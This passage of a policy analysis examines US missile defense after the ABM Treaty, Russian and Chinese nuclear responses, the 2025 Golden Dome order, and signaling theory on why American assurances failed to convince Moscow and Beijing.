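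In the summer of 2021 China also sent a glide vehicle around the world on a rocket before bringing it down in China. Beijing said it had tested a reusable spacecraft. A weapon on this path could approach the United States from the south, away from interceptors and radars meant mainly for missiles coming from the north. Ordinary ICBMs are cheaper and more accurate, so the obvious reason to want such a weapon is to get past missile defenses, although a single test does not mean that China intends to deploy it.

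### Other reasons to build more

The Chinese government has barely acknowledged its silos and has not cited missile defense as a reason for building them. Its official position, quoted in The Wire China, is that China "never has and never will engage in any nuclear arms race". If the interceptors were a pretext for the silos, Beijing would probably have cited them. But its silence also leaves Washington with little reason to think that limiting interceptors would slow the buildup. Zhao and Stefanovich say that Beijing has not made a clear case connecting the two.

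The number of warheads cannot settle the matter, because the 44 American interceptors can explain a small part of China's buildup or all of it, depending on how much of China's force Chinese planners think an American first strike would destroy. Suppose China wanted 44 more warheads to survive a first strike, one for each interceptor. If the strike destroyed half of China's force, China would have to build 88 more. If it destroyed nine-tenths, China would have to build 440 more, about as many as it has added since 2020 by the Pentagon's figures.

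American conventional weapons could add to that fear, and building silos would be one way to respond. Acton's figures imply that an attacker would need three conventional weapons accurate to 5 meters for each silo, or 900 for a field of 300. The US Army plans to have far fewer, with 48 Dark Eagles. This threat is still too small to explain why China built hundreds of silos, but Chinese planners may expect it to grow, as they do with interceptors.

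The possibility of a war over Taiwan better explains China's weapons that cannot reach the American mainland. China has expanded its force of intermediate-range DF-26 missiles, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. The Pentagon thinks China is probably also seeking nuclear weapons with yields below 10 kilotons, and that the DF-26 and an air-launched missile would be suitable for delivering them. Interceptors in Alaska give China no reason to build small, precise weapons for use in Asia. Such weapons would be useful for fighting a limited nuclear war or deterring the United States from starting one.

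Zhao and Stefanovich report that Chinese strategists also increasingly argue that the country's military power should match its status. Semafor reports that Zhao now thinks the buildup came largely from a belief that apparent Chinese weakness was inviting American assertiveness, and that the broader aim is to undermine American confidence in "overall dominance". If Zhao is right, Xi wants a larger arsenal to change how Washington behaves in general, and smaller American defenses would not satisfy him.

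The evidence for bureaucratic interest is weaker. China's Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles, gains money and influence when the arsenal grows. But Xi has purged its leaders, and Kristensen and colleagues think this makes him unlikely to hand warheads to the military in normal times. Given that distrust, he probably did not order hundreds of silos just because the force's generals asked for them.

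China's plutonium production may eventually show how large an arsenal Xi wants. In 2023 the country had enough nuclear material for roughly 1,000 warheads, but it would need to produce more to build many beyond that. It is building two reactors that, by some estimates, could yield over 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. Beijing says they are for civilian use, and some experts consider them an inefficient way to make weapons material. If China used them for warheads, it would be preparing for an arsenal far larger than it needs to overwhelm 44 US interceptors.

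### Did the reactions outweigh the benefits?

In the defense act for fiscal year 2020, Congress asked for an official answer to this question, and the Pentagon assigned the work to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The laboratory found that foreign reactions had not so far undermined the benefits of the homeland system. It credited the interceptors with keeping pace with North Korea and thought that without them the United States would have faced greater risks in crises and had less room to negotiate.

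According to the study, Russia had used the American system "as a justification" for modernizing its weapons, and its reactions appeared excessive. The study described concern about missile defense as an influence on China's buildup, but "only one of many factors". It said the overall pattern suggested that China was building a military to match its intended place in the world.

The laboratory's reasoning is sound but limited, because it compared the reactions with a benefit they could hardly affect, which was mainly protection against North Korea. If Russia adds gliders or China adds silos, the interceptors in Alaska can still shoot at a North Korean missile, so no Russian or Chinese reaction short of helping North Korea could cancel that protection. The reactions can still make the United States less safe in other ways, for example by giving an enemy more warheads to fire or by making new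 treaties harder to reach. The study acknowledged the harm to arms control but did not try to estimate the combined effect on US security. It recommended that the Pentagon consider a broader assessment of all three countries' forces.

It also warned that its conclusion might not last, because North Korea was building missiles quickly and the Pentagon was considering a layered system that would be easier to expand. Russia and China would almost certainly distrust such a system.

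### What missile defense explains

Missile defense explains some of Russia's weapon designs but little of the size of its force. Most Russian spending went to replacing old Soviet missiles, submarines and bombers, which any Russian government would have done. Avangard is the clearest response to missile defense, and Russia has deployed only 12. In China, missile defense probably contributed to the decision to put several warheads on each missile and to the testing of gliders. It does not explain China's regional weapons, and by itself it does not explain well why the arsenal began growing so fast around 2020. Nobody outside the two governments can calculate what share of either buildup was a response to missile defense.

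Whether the objections were sincere matters less for the military result. An American president in 2026 has to reckon with about 400 more Chinese warheads than the Pentagon counted in 2020, whether Xi ordered them out of fear or ambition. The weapons also give American planners new reasons to build. According to the space reporter Leonard David, RAND found a cycle in which each of the three countries justifies its military activities in space by citing the others' earlier ones. Gallagher and Sankaran reach a similar conclusion and blame worst-case assumptions in all three capitals. Both real fears and pretexts can sustain this cycle, since a minister who only wants a bigger budget can still cite American interceptors.

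Sincerity matters much more when Washington is deciding what to offer. If Chinese leaders mainly fear for their second-strike capability, a limit on American defenses might persuade them to stop at a smaller arsenal. If they want the weapons for Taiwan or for status, the United States would give up interceptors for little in return. The evidence suggests Beijing has both kinds of reasons, so a limit might slow the buildup without ending it.

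## Did the United States keep to its declared limits?

For 23 years after Bush announced the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, American governments said that their homeland defenses were not aimed at the Russian or Chinese deterrent, and the system they built was consistent with that. In January 2025 Trump ordered a different system. By the autumn of 2026 both the policy and the law had changed, but the United States had not yet built anything that could stop a large Russian or Chinese attack.

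### The word "limited"

The Obama administration stated the assurance in the Pentagon's first Ballistic Missile Defense Review, which the Missile Defense Agency (2010) included in its papers for a contractors' conference. Officials wrote that a large Russian or Chinese missile attack was "very unlikely and not the focus" of American defenses, and that the homeland system was "not intended to affect the strategic balance with those countries".

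The Pentagon's plans were consistent with this. It intended to keep the force at 30 interceptors and had just canceled two projects for more capable ones, including the multiple kill vehicle that worried Chinese experts. Officials expected 30 to be enough against North Korea and Iran "for the foreseeable future", but planned to finish 14 more silos in Alaska in case they were wrong. Three years later Hagel ordered 14 more interceptors. In the review that set out these plans, officials also rejected "any negotiated restraints" on missile defense, so the United States told Russia and China what it intended but would not guarantee it.

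In May 2014 Admiral James Winnefeld, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the United States would not rely on missile defense against Russia because it was "too hard and too expensive and too strategically destabilizing to even try". If the technology became cheap and effective, only the concern about strategic stability would still apply. Chinese experts had long suspected that difficulty and expense were the real reasons.

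A 1999 law had called for a defense against "limited" attack, and in 2016 Congress removed that part of the assurance by deleting the word "limited". The law had included the word partly because a broader aim would have confirmed Russian and Chinese fears, according to Roll Call's *Defense Bill Would Expand U.S. Missile Defense Policy* (2016). Representative Trent Franks and Senator Ted Cruz, both Republicans, proposed the change. Franks said Russia and China were developing missiles "specifically designed to exploit our weaknesses". His colleague Mike Rogers said the old law dated from a time when "Russia was a peaceful partner".

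The White House objected strongly, saying the word was there to show that the system was not built to counter "the strategic deterrence forces of Russia and China" (Reif, 2017, *Congress Rewrites Missile Defense Policy*). But Obama signed the annual defense act containing the change on December 23. The act made it American policy to maintain an "effective, robust layered missile defense system" against an increasingly complex threat.

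Thomas Karako, a missile defense specialist at CSIS, told Reif that dropping "limited" did not mean "unlimited". Kenneth Todorov, a former deputy director of the Missile Defense Agency, said that the word had never constrained his work and that the change was unnecessary. Philip Coyle, who once ran the Pentagon's weapons testing, told the Los Angeles Times that Russia and China would "use it as an excuse" for things they already wanted to do.

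If Todorov was right, the word had no military effect and mattered only as a signal to Moscow and Beijing. Congress gave up that signal without adding any interceptors.

### What Trump said in 2019 and what Congress wrote

Trump's remark in January 2019 about destroying any missile went well beyond the review he was presenting, under which the United States still relied on nuclear deterrence against Russia and China. The rest of his speech suggests the remark was not a slip. In the White House's *Remarks by President Trump and Vice President Pence*, he also promised a program that could "shield every city in the United States" and said the country would "never negotiate away our right to do this". He complained of "self-imposed limits", announced 20 more interceptors for Alaska and said he would pay for defenses in space.

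Trump did not correct the remark. His secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, later listed the review among American actions that would not have "sat well" with Putin, according to the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the 2019 Missile Defense Review*. CSIS's *The 2019 Missile Defense Review* nonetheless found "a striking degree of continuity" in the programs. This fairly described what the Pentagon was building, but foreign governments also had to consider what the president said he wanted.

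That December, Congress moved in the opposite direction by making it American policy "to rely on nuclear deterrence" against larger and more sophisticated "near-peer" missile threats, meaning those from Russia and China. Dodge (2020) complained in *The Backward Step on Missile Defense in the FY 2020 NDAA* that fellow supporters of missile defense had hardly noticed.

This was the closest the United States came to putting the assurance into law, but it was only a statement of policy that a later Congress could repeal. It also set no limit on how capable an interceptor could be. Around the same time, the Missile Defense Agency began looking for a Next Generation Interceptor. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* describes the interceptor as also intended for advanced missiles, including Russian and Chinese ones, whereas the Biden administration presented it as a defense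 against North Korea.

In the Biden administration's review, the Department of Defense (2022) wrote that the homeland system was "neither intended for, nor capable of" defeating the large Russian and Chinese missile forces. It also recognized the "interrelationship" between offensive and defensive weapons, the principle Russia had worked to get into New START.

But the assurance covered only long-range missiles. The Pentagon promised to defend American forces and allies against regional missiles "from any source" and to study protecting important sites at home from cruise missiles, "regardless of origin". These were reasonable aims after two decades of Chinese and Russian missile development, but they meant that Washington was claiming to limit its defenses against fewer kinds of missiles.

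### The order of January 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14186 on January 27, 2025, a week after returning to office. The order, published in the Federal Register as *The Iron Dome for America* (2025), required the Pentagon to plan a defense against missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". The program was later renamed Golden Dome.

Trump also wrote that, since the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, the policy he was replacing had "remained only to stay ahead of rogue-nation threats" and accidental or unauthorized launches. This is good evidence that the earlier limit was real, because he was criticizing his predecessors and had no reason to make them look restrained. His statement is also official confirmation that the limit was over.

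Several parts of the order correspond closely to what Russia and China had said they feared:

- The Pentagon was to list places to defend against "a countervalue attack by nuclear adversaries". Countervalue means aimed at cities, which is where a country would probably send its few surviving missiles after a first strike.
- It was to plan ways of defeating missiles "prior to launch" as well as in flight.
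- It was to speed up a network of missile-tracking satellites and deploy a "custody layer", meaning satellites that keep continuous watch on targets. Acton's and Sankaran's reassuring findings about Russian forces had depended on the United States not having good enough sensors.

Trump said the United States would also "guarantee its secure second-strike capability". Moscow and Beijing said his missile shield would deprive them of that same security.

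Congress changed the law to match in the defense act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed on December 18, 2025 (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*). The act deleted the sentence about relying on deterrence almost exactly six years after Congress had added it, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 10 Armed Forces*. American policy is now to maintain "a next-generation missile defense shield" against increasingly complex missiles and other aerial threats. The new text does not distinguish between North Korea's missiles and Russia's (U.S. Code, *National missile defense policy*).

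### What is the Pentagon building?

Trump gave more details on May 20, 2025. He said the shield would stop missiles "even if they are launched from other sides of the world" or from space. He spoke mostly about interceptors in orbit, which would hit missiles while their engines were still burning. General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force would run the program. Estimates of its cost have varied enormously, partly because they describe different systems:

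| Estimate | Cost | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, May 2025 | $175 billion | 3 years | A shield built around interceptors in orbit |
| Congressional Budget Office (CBO), May 2025 | $161–542 billion | 20 years | Interceptors in orbit only, based on plans to stop one or two North Korean ICBMs |
| Guetlein, March 2026 | $185 billion | 10 years | The Pentagon's own design |
| CBO, May 2026 | $1.2 trillion | 20 years | A system that fully carries out the January 2025 order |

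The last two figures work out at $18.5 billion and $60 billion a year. Either the Pentagon is not planning to build everything Trump ordered, or one of the estimates is badly wrong. Guetlein has said that outsiders misunderstand his design. But a CBO director said in August 2026 that the Pentagon had refused to brief the office on the design, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026).

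Guetlein finally described the plan on September 17, 2026. He said the program prioritized defense against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland". The Pentagon would link existing systems for those two purposes by 2028. A second stage, due by 2035, would use newer technology such as lasers and other directed-energy weapons.

The first stage is much more modest than Trump's order. It still goes beyond defending against rogue states, since Russia and China are the countries best able to mount a surprise attack on American leaders. But defending the leadership mainly protects the government's ability to order retaliation, and the ABM Treaty had allowed each country to defend its capital for much the same reason. Russia and China would have lost little if the United States stopped after this stage.

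The second stage is the one that could threaten Russia's and China's deterrents, and nobody outside the Pentagon knows how large it will be. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests of parts for orbital interceptors, and flight tests will begin in 2027. The Space Force would then order a full constellation only if Guetlein's office thought it feasible.

Funding for interceptors in orbit is also uncertain. Congress provided $5.6 billion in July 2025, about 3 percent of the CBO's lowest estimate for a system meant to stop one or two missiles. Trump asked for another $18 billion for Golden Dome in a special budget bill for 2027, but Senate Majority Leader John Thune indicated in September that the bill was unlikely to pass. Senator Angus King, a skeptic of the program, had told Pentagon officials that the "economics don't work" against hundreds or thousands of Russian or Chinese missiles.

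### How Russia and China responded

Xi and Putin criticized the plan in a joint statement in Moscow on May 8, 2025, before Trump had announced the details. In a 2019 statement, the two governments had complained only briefly that American missile defense would have an "extremely negative effect" on stability. This time they made at length the familiar argument that the United States could strike first and then shield itself from retaliation, and they included conventional weapons in the first strike. Liang (2025), in *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*, quotes their warning that American defenses would then face only a "radically weakened retaliatory strike".

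Russian officials sounded calmer when they spoke for Russia alone. The day after Trump's announcement, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the shield a sovereign matter for the United States. A day later, Ryabkov said that Russia had to take it "very seriously", but that Russian missiles could "reliably break through" any defense. In 2001, Putin had given much the same reason for staying calm. However, Ryabkov called interceptors in orbit "extremely destabilizing".

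Raymond Wang and Lachlan MacKenzie surveyed Chinese and Russian commentary for CSIS's *Golden Dome for America*. Two Chinese scholars called Golden Dome a "fundamental break" with the Obama administration's focus on rogue states, and another Chinese specialist, Guo Xiaobing, said it was the first program to openly target Russia and China. But many Chinese and Russian writers doubted that the United States could build it or pay for it. Aleksandr Ermakov, a Russian analyst, guessed from leaks that the aim might be to defeat attacks from North Korea and Iran but only to reduce the damage from Russian and Chinese attacks. Guetlein's later account was fairly close to Ermakov's guess.

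Wang and MacKenzie also found a good deal of hypocrisy in Russia's and China's objections. Russia has reportedly planned to put a nuclear weapon in orbit, which would violate the Outer Space Treaty, and China has tested an orbital weapon that could violate the treaty if used. Their complaints about weapons in space are therefore weaker than their complaint about second-strike capability.

New START expired on February 5, 2026, with no replacement. Russia never carried out its 2010 threat to leave the treaty over American missile defenses, although it suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. American opponents of an extension mostly argued that the United States had to be free to respond to China's nuclear buildup.

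Xi and Putin met again in Beijing on May 20, 2026. They blamed Washington's "irresponsible policy" for the loss of the treaty and called Golden Dome an "unlimited" defense against all types of missiles, according to Reuters' *Russia and China scold the United States over 'Golden Dome' plans*. They used Trump's own phrase, "peer adversaries". Russia also backed China's refusal to join US-Russian nuclear talks. The same day, Russia released what it said was footage of its troops loading nuclear warheads onto Iskander missile launchers in an exercise.

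Russia and China were right about what Trump had ordered, but the Pentagon has not paid for anything that could be described as "unlimited". The two governments said in 2025 that his plans created "hardly surmountable obstacles" to arms control. By 2026 there was no treaty left to build on, and China was not willing to negotiate one.

### Was this a broken promise?

Supporters of the new policy say the defense had to change because the threat did. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) points to the growth of Chinese, Russian and North Korean missile forces, and to Russian nuclear threats that it believes have had some effect. It also asks whether the existing system is still adequate against North Korea alone. If that system isn't, the United States would have needed a larger defense even if relations with Russia and China had stayed friendly.

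The argument about threats is serious. A government whose rival threatens to use one or two nuclear weapons has reason to want a defense that can stop them, even if it can't stop hundreds. The Biden administration had already written in 2022 that missile defense could deny an attacker "small-scale coercive nuclear attacks". A government that builds such a limited defense need not be preparing for a first strike, although a rival would find it hard to tell whether it was.

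Defenders can also say that the United States broke no promise. Bush and Obama had described what their defenses were for and openly refused to accept limits on them. They had tied the assurance to good relations. The 2010 review said that the United States and Russia were "no longer enemies" and that there was "no significant prospect of war between them". Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022.

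This is legally correct, but it largely supports what Russia and China had been saying. A country relies on its nuclear deterrent when relations are bad, so an assurance that holds only while relations are good lapses just when the country needs it. If American statements described only current policy, Moscow and Beijing were right to give them little weight when ordering missiles that would stay in service for decades.

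### Did the distrust bring about what it feared?

Trump's order fit the Chinese experts' prediction of an expansion better than their explanation for it. It came after an election, without a technical breakthrough or the pretext of North Korea, and Trump named his targets openly. Obama's officials seem to have meant what they said, since they canceled more capable interceptors and fought to keep the word "limited" in the law. Russia and China had less reason to distrust those officials than to distrust their successors.

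Russian and Chinese weapons gave Americans reasons to abandon the limit. In his order, Trump cited the "next-generation delivery systems" of peer and near-peer adversaries, along with their own air and missile defenses. Putin had justified some of those delivery systems as a response to American missile defense, and Trump now used them to help justify a much larger shield.

But the desire for such a shield is older than these weapons. Trump presented his order as finishing what Reagan had started. China's rapid buildup cannot have given Trump the idea, because he had promised to protect every American city in January 2019, before that buildup began.

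China's buildup may have helped Trump get his missile defense goal into law. In December 2019, eleven months after his speech, Congress voted to rely on deterrence against Russia and China. It deleted that language in December 2025. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and most of China's buildup happened between the two votes, and the House Armed Services Committee cited "rapidly expanding Chinese and Russian nuclear arsenals" in its summary of the 2025 act. But Democrats controlled the House in 2019 and Republicans controlled both chambers in 2025, so the vote might have changed even without China's buildup.

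Russia's refusal of the earlier American offers probably mattered less. Even if Putin had accepted Bush's terms in 2008 and sent officers to Poland, those terms would not have stopped Trump from signing the same order 17 years later.

Wang and MacKenzie expect Beijing to see Golden Dome as proof that it was right to build more weapons. They also think the program may influence Russian and Chinese forces even if the United States ends it after Trump. A future president could cancel the space-based interceptors before any were launched, as Obama canceled the interceptors planned for Poland, and still face the missiles that Russia and China had ordered in the meantime.

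## What would have made the assurances believable

A government can say its defenses are meant for someone else whether its aims are limited or hostile. An assurance therefore changes a rival's mind only if a hostile government would have been less willing to give it. Most of what Washington offered between 2001 and 2013 fails the tests that political scientists have derived from this principle.

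### When a defense looks like an attack

Many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British navy. A fleet large enough to protect Britain's shipping could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. Between the world wars, Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald told the Japanese that "Nobody wanted Japan to be insecure". Jervis thought this missed the point, because the danger to Japan came from what the navy could do, whatever Britain wanted.

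The dilemma nearly disappears if governments can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A peaceful state can then buy only defensive weapons, and its rivals will get a warning if it starts buying offensive ones. Diplomats tried to draw this line in the interwar disarmament talks. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga objected that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that a blurred line still leaves clear cases on either side. Jervis mostly agreed with Simon, since some defenses, such as forts, cannot be used to invade.

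Nuclear deterrence reverses the usual distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. A state that can shield its cities from retaliation is freer to attack, so Jervis counted city defenses as offensive. He counted submarine missiles as defensive because they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets. Bush's 2001 assurance used "defense" in its everyday sense, but Russian and Chinese planners used it in Jervis's sense, which also underlay the ABM Treaty.

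Jervis also discussed a problem similar to the one North Korea later created. A state content with deterrence could show it by giving up the means to hunt missile submarines, but the United States also wanted to hunt the Soviet attack submarines that threatened its sea lanes to Europe. He thought the two missions were different enough to separate, and that Washington might gain by giving up some protection against an unlikely threat to reassure Moscow. The equivalent in missile defense would have been to accept a system that worked less well against Iran or North Korea but plainly could not reach Russian or Chinese missiles. Obama's first SM-3 interceptors in Europe came close to that, until his plan added a faster interceptor.

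### Signals that a hostile state would not send

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways to make a signal costly. Leaders can tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by spending money in advance, such as on mobilizing troops. An honest leader loses little by tying hands, because voters only punish a broken commitment.

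Unfortunately, the risk of being punished by voters holds leaders to their threats better than to their assurances. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that voters are more likely to punish a leader for making concessions than for being tough. He cites experiments in which leaders lost less support for breaking an assurance than for breaking a threat, or lost none at all. The response to Golden Dome fits this. Senator King objected to its economics, which he could do without mentioning any promise to Moscow or Beijing.

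That leaves sunk costs, which even an honest government bears. A state that disarms to reassure one rival exposes itself to others. Yoder adds that an arms control agreement is convincing only if its terms favor the state that needs reassuring, because a hostile government would readily sign a treaty that favored itself. A limit on interceptors would have met this condition because it would have reduced US freedom to respond to North Korea and Iran. That restriction would have made it hard to get 67 votes in the Senate.

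Andrew Kydd, in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), showed that trustworthy governments can still reassure each other if they will take risks for cooperation that untrustworthy ones will not. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out his model as a game with two rounds. In each round both governments choose whether to cooperate, and they see each other's first choice before making the second. The points are:

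| Outcome for a government | If it is benign | If it is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other's cooperation | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| The other exploits its cooperation | −1 | −1 |

The points in the first round are multiplied by α, which measures how much is at stake in that round compared with the second. If α is too small, a hostile government will cooperate at first so that it can cheat later for more. If α is too large, a benign government will not dare to go first. Let *t* be the probability that each government gives to the other being benign. With these points, and *t* below one half, first-round cooperation identifies a benign government when

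2*t* ≤ α ≤ 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*).

At the lower limit, a hostile government gains as much by cheating at once as by waiting. At the upper limit, a benign government finds the hope of later cooperation only just worth the risk. If *t* is 0.3, the first step can be worth from 0.6 to 1.5 times the second. If *t* is 0.1, the range shrinks to 0.2 to 0.25. A suitable first step always exists, but distrustful governments need a small one and have little room for error in choosing it.

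When Yoder and Haynes had people play this game in a laboratory, cooperation was most informative at intermediate stakes, as Kydd's model implies. But players cooperated less often than the model implies, and low initial trust did more damage. So even a well-chosen American offer would probably have left some suspicion in Moscow.

Most of the American offers were too small to be convincing. Letting Russia measure one SM-3 test, for example, risked so little that a hostile government might have done it too. Washington did not offer a permanent cap on interceptors, which would have been too large a first step because even a president with limited aims could not expect the Senate to approve it.

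### Why strength makes promises harder to believe

A powerful state's threats are easy to believe, but its assurances are not, because little can stop it from breaking them. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that strong states therefore need a reputation for restraint. Bush left the ABM Treaty legally and with due notice, but he also showed that the United States would drop a limit on its defenses once the limit became inconvenient.

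Yoder also observes that a rising state has reason to behave well while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later, so its good behavior is poor evidence of its intentions. He has in mind countries like China, whose restraint American officials struggled to interpret when its arsenal was small. But the argument also applies to a state whose technology is still improving. Chinese experts discounted American restraint on missile defense because they thought the United States could not yet build a system that would stop China's missiles.

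Threats can also undermine assurances directly. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly 2024) studies governments that threaten a country to change its behavior and must also convince it that they will hold back if it complies. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma. American officials faced it over THAAD when they used a supposedly harmless system to pressure China.

*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on coercion, recommends dealing with "spoilers", people who could carry out the threat even after the target complies. For example, before Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015, legislation had defined how far Congress could interfere with sanctions relief. In missile defense, the likely spoilers were Congress and future presidents, and no assurance after 2001 restrained either from building more interceptors.

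### How much should a rival learn from an assurance?

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a rival thinks it equally likely that American aims are limited, meaning that Washington only wants to stop a few missiles from rogue states, or expansive, meaning that it hopes to neutralize the rival's deterrent. By Bayes's rule, the rival's belief that the aims are limited should become

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*),

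where *p* is its earlier belief, *a* is the chance that a state with limited aims would act as the United States did, and *b* is the chance that an expansive state would do the same. Here *p* starts at 50 percent.

| What the rival sees | *a* (limited aims) | *b* (expansive aims) | New belief that aims are limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington says its aims are limited | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |
| Washington accepts a binding cap | 0.80 | 0.10 | 89% |
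| Washington refuses the cap | 0.20 | 0.90 | 18% |
| Washington refuses, and domestic politics would make even a limited state refuse 70% of the time | 0.70 | 0.90 | 44% |

The statement is very weak evidence because an honest government and a lying one would both make it. It would take 39 independent statements of this kind to persuade the rival as much as one accepted cap. Repeated statements would not be independent, since a government that has lied once will repeat the lie.

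The last two rows differ only in what the rival assumes about American politics. A Russian analyst who ignored the Senate could take Washington's refusal as strong evidence of hostile aims, but one who remembered the fight over New START's preamble should have learned very little from it. Reality was probably closer to the last row, so Moscow and Beijing had less reason for alarm at the refusals than they claimed.

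The effect also depends on the rival's starting beliefs. If the rival initially sees only a 10 percent chance that American aims are limited, an accepted cap raises this to 47 percent, while a statement barely changes it. Chinese experts, who attributed American restraint to a lack of means, probably started closer to 10 percent than to 50.

While a binding cap is in force, it also limits the number of interceptors even if the rival has misjudged the president, a benefit that these percentages leave out. Jervis noted that leaders cannot commit their successors to the same path. Suppose the cap has made the rival 89 percent confident that the current president has limited aims, but each change of president brings a 10 percent chance of a turn to expansive ones. After three changes, the rival's confidence falls to about 65 percent. A Russian missile can stay in service through that many changes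 of president. A later president can withdraw from the cap, as Bush did from the ABM Treaty, but building the extra interceptors and radars takes time, which the rival can use to respond.

### The American assurances by kind

Sorting the main assurances by cost and reversibility helps explain why they achieved so little:

| Kind | Assurance | Cost to the United States | How Washington could reverse it | Result |
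|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Declarations in 2001, 2010 and 2012 that the defenses had other targets | Almost none | A new statement | Objections continued; Trump changed the policy in 2025 |
| Transparency | Russian visits and liaison officers at the European sites, 2007–08 | Some secrecy, and friction with the host countries | End the access | No agreement |
| Transparency | Invitation to measure an SM-3 test, 2011 | Data on one interceptor | Build a faster interceptor | Russia did not accept |
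| Unilateral restraint | Offer to delay switching on the European system, 2007 | Some delay | One order | No agreement |
| Unilateral restraint | Cancellation of the Polish interceptors and Czech radar, 2009 | Criticism at home and from allies | A new decision and years of building | Putin praised it; the dispute moved to the Block IIB |
| Unilateral restraint | Cancellation of the Block IIB, 2013 | Little, since the program was already late | A new program and years of work | Russia denied that it was a concession |
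| Binding limit | Moscow Treaty on offensive warheads, 2002 | Little, since Bush had already chosen the level | Three months' notice, then reloading stored warheads | Russia signed, but interceptors stayed unlimited |
| Binding limit | New START's ban on converting missile launchers to hold interceptors, 2010 | Little, since the Pentagon had no such plan | Three months' notice | Russia signed, and reserved the right to leave over a buildup |
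| Binding limit | A cap on the number, speed or location of interceptors | Less freedom to respond to Iran and North Korea | Withdrawal, followed by visible construction | Washington did not offer one after 2001 |

The United States gave up so little by accepting the two binding limits that Russia could learn almost nothing from them about American aims in missile defense. The most informative limit would have been the one in the last row.

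The United States gave up more with the 2009 cancellation than with any other step on missile defense in these years, and Russia received it best. But Obama gave Iran as the reason, and Yoder points out that a government cannot learn much from another's friendly act if it doesn't know which issue prompted it. The 2013 cancellation was even weaker evidence of friendly intentions, because a government with hostile aims might also have dropped an interceptor that was behind schedule.

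### Two restraints that Moscow accepted

On July 31, 1991, President George H.W. Bush and Gorbachev signed START, which limited each country to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers carrying no more than 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. Inspectors from each country visited the other's bases to check compliance. Both countries had made the cuts by December 5, 2001, eight days before President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty.

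START limited the same kinds of weapons on both sides, so each president could show his own skeptics what the other side had given up, and inspectors could count most of it. No third country had an arsenal large enough to make 6,000 warheads look inadequate. Missile defense was harder to trade. Russia's interceptors around Moscow did not threaten the American deterrent, so Washington had little reason to seek a limit on them in return for one that would also restrict its defenses against Iran and North Korea. Inspectors could have verified the limits Russia wanted on the numbers and locations of interceptors, though they cannot easily measure how well an interceptor deals with decoys.

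Each side in a bargain can accept a different kind of limit. Jervis described the Washington naval agreements of 1922, in which Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. This left Japan unable to defeat the American fleet far from home and made it hard for the United States to attack Japan. A similar trade in the 2000s might have exchanged a limit on American interceptors for cuts in Russia's ten-warhead missiles or a ceiling on China's arsenal.

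The reciprocal withdrawals of tactical nuclear weapons, the short-range kind meant for battlefields and ships, are a harder case for the theory. On September 27, 1991, Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched tactical weapons and take others off its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar steps on October 5. They signed no treaty and arranged no inspections.

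Both wanted these cuts for their own reasons. The Soviet Union was breaking up after the failed coup in August, and neither government wanted thousands of small warheads scattered across its republics. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance in Europe, had already dissolved, so American nuclear artillery in Germany had few targets left. Bush also acted first, without waiting for negotiations.

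Trusting the other side by mistake would also have done little harm. Each country kept thousands of long-range weapons and could still have retaliated if the other had cheated on the short-range ones. Jervis argued that states can trust more easily when they can survive a broken promise. American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all of its 1991 pledges. Outsiders could not settle the matter without inspections, but the American deterrent was not in danger either way.

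By that standard, Russia could have safely accepted weaker assurances on missile defense, since its missiles would have overwhelmed the American system anyway. China could not have done so in the 2000s, when a broken promise might have deprived it of most of its ability to retaliate. Yet the United States made its most detailed offers to Russia and gave China mainly statements and invitations to talk.

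### Would anything have satisfied Moscow?

American officials had reason to suspect that Russia would have complained whatever they offered. It kept objecting after the cancellations of 2009 and 2013, and the dispute helped it divide NATO. The best evidence is that Russia refused Clinton's draft in 2000, even though the draft included a binding cap and inspections. But Washington already planned to raise that cap, so the refusal does not show how Russia would have responded to a lasting cap.

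Moscow had accepted limits from Washington before. It lived with the ABM Treaty for almost thirty years, and although it declared in 1991 that START would depend on that treaty, it stayed in START until the agreement expired in 2009. A bare promise also helped during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President John F. Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* cites research in Russian archives by Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who found that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was preparing to accept that pledge without the secret trade of American missiles in Turkey. Khrushchev was under far more pressure than Putin ever was over Poland, so the comparison shows only that Moscow did not reject American promises on principle.

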